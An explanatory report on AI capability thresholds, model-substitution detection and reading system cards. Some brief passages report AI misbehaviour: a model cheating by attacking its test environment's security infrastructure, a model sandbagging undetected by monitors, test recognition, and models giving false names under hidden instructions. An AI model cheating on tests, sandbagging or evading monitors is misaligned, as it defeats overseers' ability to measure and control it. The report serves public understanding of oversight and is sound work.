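# Finding out how capable a deployed AI system is: what parents, clinicians and policymakers can learn from outside

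## What a capability level is and who assigns it

The companies that train large AI models do not know everything a new model will be able to do, so they test it. Most of this testing is meant to improve the product, but since 2023 the leading developers have also tested for a short list of abilities that could contribute to disaster, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its rules for this work in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now have similar documents.

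In each document, the developer describes an ability that it considers too dangerous to release without extra protection, and this description serves as a threshold. A model whose abilities cross the threshold has reached a capability level, a named tier in that developer's scheme. A capability determination is a named party's recorded decision about whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Today that party is almost always the company that built the model. Parents, doctors and legislators hear about the determination afterwards and see little of the evidence behind it.

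### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, in tests led by security experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and linked them into a working attack. When the browser opened an HTML file, the attack broke out of the browser's protective compartment and ran commands on the computer underneath. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. These results describe Astra's capability. A system's capability is what it can do when someone makes a competent attempt to get it to do it. Researchers call that attempt elicitation, and the quality of a capability test depends on how well it is done.

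A customer who opens ChatGPT and asks for the same attack should get a refusal. OpenAI has trained the model to decline, added classifiers (separate programs that screen for abuse), set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and restricted the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. These safeguards limit what users get but leave the model's ability in place. The exploit-writing scores that OpenAI published for Astra come from a special access programme, Daybreak Blue, not from the default product.

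Safeguards also sometimes fail. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring are there partly to catch the other 8.5%. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix security flaws in their own systems.

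A model's usual behaviour is also separate from its capability level. OpenAI gave both models very hard exploit-writing tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. Nobody could have worked out which model would behave better from knowing which was more capable, or the reverse.

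An outside tester who gets a refusal has measured a safeguard rather than the model's capability, and a low score may also reflect a safeguard. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists among good practices checking whether a poor result reflects a real limit, a refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model could sandbag without the monitors noticing.

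A capability level describes a model, usually at its best performance. But people use a deployed system, which combines a model with instructions, tools, filters and settings. The same model can behave noticeably differently in a coding assistant, a homework helper and a hospital's note-taking software.

### The developers' schemes

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research itself. The scheme has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open routes without precedent. The wording for each area is more exact. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

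- It can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, with no human intervening. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.)
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when the user supplies nothing but the goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them. A High finding in biology or cybersecurity calls for security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse. A finding of Critical, the highest level, calls for safeguards during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical. OpenAI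 worked them out in the summer of 2026, when its model Astra was already close to that threshold. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release by some weeks, tightened isolation and monitoring, and judged the resulting safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days after declaring it Critical.

OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its newer practices as work in progress. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document relating its practices to Californian and European law, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation. Anyone who quotes an OpenAI threshold should check the date of the text it comes from.

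Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers different ground, with four thresholds. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed it as current (Anthropic, 2026). One threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A second concerns novel weapons of that kind, where the model would stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to commit grave sabotage, so it depends as much on how people use a model as on what it can do. The fourth covers automated research.

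A model reaches that last level if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the speed of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubled speed means two years of compounded progress in one. For example, if the computing power behind a model and the efficiency of its algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double speed it would grow 81 times in one year.

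Anthropic's list does not include cybersecurity, so a Claude model could have every skill that OpenAI found in Astra and still not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds because of them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to hold the company to its public mission. They need the approval of both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. The consequences of crossing a threshold are less strict than at OpenAI. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the recommendations if other companies do not, though it expects, without guaranteeing, to meet those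 for known weapons and sabotage. For known weapons, it plans to keep or improve its current protections, including classifiers and bounties for people who find ways around them. For automated research, its plans include logging all critical AI development and carrying out ambitious security projects. Anthropic promises to delay development only in stated circumstances, for instance when it has a model this capable, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

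Google's Frontier Safety Framework is another framework of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in all such frameworks the developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests for them, and uses the results to decide on safeguards or further development. Some frameworks attach particular safeguards to a level, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Google introduced its thresholds in 2024 as "critical capability levels". It uses "critical" for every threshold, whereas OpenAI uses it only for the upper of two tiers.

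The public learns of these determinations mainly through system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. Some developers call them model cards, and their quality varies widely. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the case on sabotage as a series of claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and states the argument's limitations.

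### Reached, not reached, cannot be ruled out

Besides deciding that a model has or has not reached a capability level, a developer can conclude that it cannot rule the level out. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not established that Astra had the capability, but it acted on the possibility, as a doctor splints an arm when a fracture cannot be ruled out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it.

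By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra had "reached" the level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers were in the training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and during it discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

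The evidence that a model has "not reached" a capability level can be strong or weak, and a convincing case takes more work as models become more capable. The easiest method is to compare the model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, little more needs doing. This argument is usually unavailable for a frontier model. Testers can then look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate the threat, for example by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with and without the model and comparing success rates.

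In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force. It acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone. A stricter judge might have concluded from the same evidence that crossing the threshold "cannot be ruled out", but no one outside the company had the authority to choose between the two conclusions.

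A finding also applies only to the definition it was made under. Anthropic replaced its whole policy two weeks after the February determination that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold, and it revised the definition of automated research in April and again in July, so the February finding does not automatically carry over. Under the July text, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress holds steady, even if Anthropic believes that progress would be far slower without AI's help.

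A reader also should not infer a determination from a company's conduct. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, so a threshold may have been crossed. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. But Anthropic reserves the right to pause whenever it sees fit, so a reader cannot tell from a pause alone which threshold, if any, a model has crossed.

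### What parents, clinicians and policymakers ask

A parent wants to know whether a chatbot will encourage a lonely fourteen-year-old to confide only in it, whether it will play a sexual character, and whether it can teach fractions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a capability level for any of this. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, and Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects. OpenAI's overview of Astra reports that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol for users under 18. That finding is about behaviour and has no bearing on the model's Critical rating, so a parent can't learn anything from the rating about the product on their child's phone.

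A clinician needs to know how often a particular deployed system is wrong in ordinary use, and for which patients. A capability level depends instead on the best performance a skilled tester can draw out, and a model that can reach the right diagnosis under expert prompting may still miss it in a hurried consultation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names false medical information among the failures that developers already need to prevent, and calls for auditors to examine addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, but the developers' thresholds do not measure these harms.

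Capability levels suit the question policymakers ask, which is whether a model has become dangerous to the public at large, but each company defines its own levels. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute in Boston, credited OpenAI with unusually good disclosure but objected that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so outsiders cannot match it to another developer's level. The US government has its own cyber threshold, but it is classified. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. At least one company, Anthropic, partly supports outside assessment, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are good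 enough.

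## Finding out which model a product runs

Developers determine the capabilities of models, but parents, clinicians and officials deal with products, and a product's name seldom identifies the model it runs. An outsider therefore has to find out which model a product runs before reading reports about its capabilities. For example, someone who read OpenAI's report on Astra while using a product that still ran GPT-5.6 Sol would underestimate almost fivefold how often the product's model complies with forbidden cyber requests.

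### How names and models come apart

A brand usually covers several models. "Claude" includes Fable, Mythos and Opus, each in numbered versions. Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the two differ widely in ability.

A product can also switch models between questions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that send certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus is the fallback because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic tells users whenever a switch happens, and it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all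 users. But at launch most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so a pharmacologist might have received mainly Opus's answers from a product called Fable.

Other companies may switch models without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two motives. A smaller model costs less to run, and a provider with heavy traffic may want to move requests to a less busy model. A provider can also keep the same model but compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and money and is hard to notice. On a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2% originally and 77.8% when compressed. Cai and colleagues warn that compression might still affect a model's safety or introduce biases.

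A product can also change over time while keeping its name, as Grok and Claude did in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recalls three incidents that year in which altered standing instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

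The maker of a third-party app typically rents a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and need not tell customers whose model it is. The app maker may not know either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of them. In closer tests of three services, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a particular model), 11 failed an identity check. They caution that failing the check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. They tested access for programmers, not finished apps, but a health app built on one of these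 endpoints would inherit its errors.

### One model under two names

Sometimes two products share a model but differ in their safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, for which Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards.

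The two products therefore have the same capability level, but what a user can get from them differs sharply. At the June launch, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest cybersecurity model in the world. When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable made no progress, although the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic considered the two products effectively equal in the more than 95% of sessions where no classifier intervened.

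A reader therefore has to check which name a published result belongs to. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the system card in which 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. A Fable subscriber can take this as evidence about the underlying model but shouldn't expect the same help. Even the name may not be enough to identify the version. In June, Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, and its announcement called that version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another.

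### Testing for a substitute

Asking a model to identify itself is an obvious check but an unreliable one. Cai and colleagues found that models could at best name their family and developer, and answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A single hidden instruction to identify as Llama, made by Meta, was usually enough to make other companies' models give a false name.

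Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because a model picks each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. Cai and colleagues turned the chance off and sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, but the outputs still never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A tester therefore has to compare many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the standard method, which works roughly as follows.

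1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten continuations of every fragment from the service, and as many from a trusted reference copy with the same settings. That makes 250 from each.
3. Line up pairs of continuations of the same fragment and count the positions at which they agree. Work out the average agreement within the service's outputs (A), within the reference's outputs (B), and between the two sets (C).
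4. Compute the distance A + B − 2C. If both sets come from the same model, two outputs from different sets should agree about as often as two from one set, so the distance should be near zero. Suppose outputs agree at 12 positions within each set but at only 9 across them. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.
5. Check whether chance could explain the distance. One method is to shuffle all the outputs into two random piles, compute the distance again, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the service and the reference differ.

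In trials with known alterations, such as compression, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with ten samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with two reference copies of its model, one at full precision and one at a common lower precision, and failed it only if it differed from both. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. One Perplexity endpoint's outputs differed from those of the Llama model it advertised about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

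Failing this test shows that the outputs differ, but not why they differ or whether users are worse off. The provider may have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark to its text or implemented a setting incorrectly. On a set of programming problems, endpoints whose outputs differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the correlation was moderate.

A pass is weak evidence if the provider is trying to hide something. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed version of the model, and the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. The test also rarely detected compression in smaller models, even when every answer came from the compressed version. A provider can also learn to recognise well-known test questions and use the real model only for those.

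Honest providers cause the opposite problem. They choose their own temperature, discourage repetition and add standing instructions, usually without documenting any of it, and each choice shifts the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. It first shows that an adapted form of Gao's test, once recalibrated to tolerate this honest variation, never detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers, given 200 requests.

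Their own method scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model. An honest provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the method first finds the single temperature that best accounts for that shift. Answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected probably came from another model. The tester counts these answers and compares the count with what the advertised model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

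Across 26 endpoints that ran the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the advertised model's previous release running on its developer's own platform, the method detected nothing even with 400 requests. Buyers have good reason to worry about being given an outdated version.

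*AgentProv* (2026) argues that text is becoming a less reliable way to identify models that act as agents, and that text-based tests can lead to false accusations against honest providers. Its test compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs it evaluated.

### Why closed models mostly escape

All these tests need a trusted reference to compare the product with. A tester can get one for Llama by downloading the weights and running the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so *API-TAIL* cannot check those models, and neither can the more sensitive methods that compare the exact probabilities a model assigns to each word.

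The best remaining reference is the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with the official ones, looking at where the model's factual knowledge runs out. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller meaningful money, and it wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine endpoints. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. These methods can expose a dishonest reseller but not the developer, because the developer controls the reference. If OpenAI replaced a model behind its official API, the reference would change too.

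The model behind a consumer app is even harder to identify. An app has its own instructions, tools and perhaps a memory of past chats, so its answers will differ from the official API's even when the model is the same. The user usually can't set the temperature, and a parent won't type in 250 prompts by hand.

An outsider with API access can compare a closed model's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.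 Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided the necessary probabilities.

The 2026 method from Chauvin's group works without them. It searches for prompts to which the model, at its lowest temperature, sometimes begins its reply with one word and sometimes with another. Even a slight change to the model tends to make one of those words disappear from the replies. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed in this way. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. But the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the model's first word.

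Hardware could be used to identify the model more reliably. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area and produce evidence of exactly which software and weights they are using. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which seems a small loss. The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider also has to agree to set it up, so an outsider can't do this alone, but a large buyer could demand it in a contract.

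### Records to ask for

For a closed model, an outsider depends mostly on what the supplier is willing to document. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that getting this documentation may take persistence. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. A hospital or school district negotiating a contract has more leverage than a single user.

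- **The version identifier.** This should be the exact string that the software sends to the supplier, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because "GPT-4o" can refer to several releases. The vendor should give one for every model that may answer a request, name each model's developer, and specify any compression and which set of safeguards applies.
- **The change log.** An identifier alone is not enough, because a provider can point an old name at a new model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many weights. Its public change log recorded the switch, which also confirmed one of the eight changes that Chauvin's group had detected. A useful log also covers standing instructions and filters, since the Grok incidents involved only the instructions.
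- **The date of the last update.** The buyer can compare it with the date of the system card and of any local testing. If a hospital validated its note-taking software in March and the vendor changed the model in May, the hospital's results describe the earlier system.

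## Reading a developer's capability report

With a version identifier and a date, an outsider can look up the model's system card. These cards are long, and much of the text is for specialists. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. Parents and clinicians may want the earlier chapters, which cover answers to users under 18 (from page 10), answers to health questions as tested by HealthBench (from page 17), and hallucinations, or confident false statements (from page 19).

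The determinations themselves are short. To judge one, a reader can ask six questions:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use?
2. Which threshold did the developer compare it with?
3. Which tests bear on that threshold?
4. How hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance?
5. What human or other baseline gives the scores a meaning?
6. What result would have changed the conclusion?

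OpenAI's biology determination for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026, is a good example to practise on. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined the model before release and gives its own figures in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

### The version and the threshold

SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Some had the full protections that customers get, one had the biology classifiers switched off, and an unreleased "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards. One test asked the model to help get hazardous sequences past the screening software that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The variants with full protections refused every request, but the variant without classifiers refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied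 an updated variant that refused all of them.

Both 2.1% and 100% are correct refusal rates for "GPT-6.2 Astra". Quoting only the 2.1% would wrongly suggest that the public product gives this help freely, while quoting only the 100% would hide the fact that classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals in the first variant. SecureBio wanted the model itself to refuse as well, because attackers can sometimes trick classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. Capability has to be judged from the railfree variant, because refusal rates don't measure it. That variant scored 69.8% on the same test, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

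Developers can mix up versions too, which matters for any test involving refusals. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

The GPT-6.2 card covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI found that both meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

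Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

Readers should check the verb in a determination. In June, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, which may be a precaution rather than a finding. In November, it determined that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. That finding changed little in practice, because OpenAI was already applying High-level protections in June. A finding of Critical would have brought stricter requirements, so a reader of the biology chapter should spend most of their time on why OpenAI did not rate the models Critical.

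### Tests, effort and baselines

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps with the third question. It has separate headings for evaluations used to assess High biological capability, evaluations used to assess Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". Readers checking why the model did not reach Critical can start with the second group.

Some of the card's most interesting tests have an unclear connection to either threshold. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three that are exploratory:

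- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. With so few results, though, two or three lucky estimates could noticeably change the score.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and their novelty separately. It regards this kind of creativity as a possible route to dangerous research that would be hard to anticipate.
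- In a test by Sequitur Research, the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and designs a two-stage check of its own results.

All three seem closer to the Critical definition than a written exam is. But because they are exploratory, a high score on any of them might not have led OpenAI to declare the model Critical.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a written exam of hard questions drawn from biology research and laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. Anthropic uses the same test for its threshold on known weapons, which resembles OpenAI's High threshold. The score is therefore good evidence about whether the model reaches High, but weak evidence about whether it reaches Critical.

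SecureBio made a reasonable effort to get the model's best performance. It took suggestions from OpenAI on how to do this but chose its own methods, and it ran the virology test at least ten times. It also left refused questions out of the score, which gives a better estimate of what the model knows. For example, if a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 60%, rather than the 36% it would get if refusals counted as wrong answers. The estimate could still be too high or too low, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

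SecureBio had less than three weeks to test the model. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and handed in its final report on 13 November. An attacker could spend months on the same model, so results from a few weeks of testing are better read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

The number of attempts can also change a score a lot. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who can try ten times and recognise a correct answer will succeed about 89% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. More generally, weak elicitation, meaning poor methods of drawing out what a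 model can do, can distort a result even more. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

A higher effort setting doesn't always improve a model's score. Anthropic first stated that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at the "max" effort setting, then corrected this to "high". Testers need to try several settings, and the developer's report should name the setting used for each score.

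Even careful testers can get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model also did slightly worse on the tests for High biological capability. Mowshowitz raises the possibility of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), though he says his worry comes more from a general concern about it than from these scores. An ordinary trade-off in training could also explain the small drop.

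Readers need a baseline to interpret the 61% score. Human experts scored 21.6%, so the model did far better than they did. An earlier model can also serve as a baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology but lower on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed, with no distinct jump in capability. A third baseline is published work. When SecureBio asked the railfree variant to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, it scored between 77.9% and 106.6% depending on the task, so it sometimes beat the published result.

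None of these baselines exactly matches the High threshold, which depends on how much a novice gains from using the model. Only a trial with novices measures that directly. A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and still be unable to help a beginner complete a procedure that requires hands-on skill.

### Conclusions without reasons

The sixth question is the hardest to answer from a system card. OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High even though its scores on the High-level tests had slipped, so a small drop evidently doesn't change that rating. For Critical, a reader would want OpenAI to have specified a deciding result in advance, such as the model matching specialists on a stated share of design tasks. Otherwise, OpenAI could keep the same conclusion whether the scores rose or fell. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve Critical in biology but is "not so confident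 that they don't". SecureBio's figures can't settle whether they do, because they come mostly from tests of other abilities.

This problem was more obvious in 2025, when critics complained that developers published strong test results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that the test was nearly useless for comparing stronger models, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of High, but did not explain why these scores fell short or what score would have been enough.

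Google's finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar gaps. Google concluded that the model did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, but it reported results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic did list thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but that did not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have them.

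The developers may have been right about all these models. Gemini's cybersecurity scores were low enough to make Google's conclusion plausible, even though Google gave no threshold. Developers also have a good reason to keep some biology questions secret, since a detailed test could help an attacker. But that doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the human baseline or, in most cases, the score that would have changed the decision.

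*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. It recommended more openness where reporting was still limited.

Reports have improved since then. The separate headings in the GPT-6.2 card address part of the criticism by showing which tests OpenAI used for which threshold. Developers also admit more. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with openly reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement and that both GPT-6.2 models had at first become easier to trick into forbidden answers. SecureBio's complaint about refusals led OpenAI to change the model before release, which shows what outside testing can add. SecureBio also checked its own assessment against AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators.

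Anthropic now states some of its doubts. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

The outside group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the judgement on novel weapons and noted how much that judgement depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for the threshold that the group knew of was an RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8. Human studies are probably the better evidence on whether a model can replace a specialist, but they are slow and expensive. Outsiders also can't rerun them, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the participants did.

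### How much developers disclose

The six questions apply to one card at a time, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index compares whole companies. It scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses a model's size or the sources of its training data. A high score means the company discloses a lot about its models, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

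Changes to the index explain part of the fall since 2024, so not all of it reflects growing secrecy. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it made several of them stricter. It also included four companies for the first time, and all four scored low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine averaged about 49.

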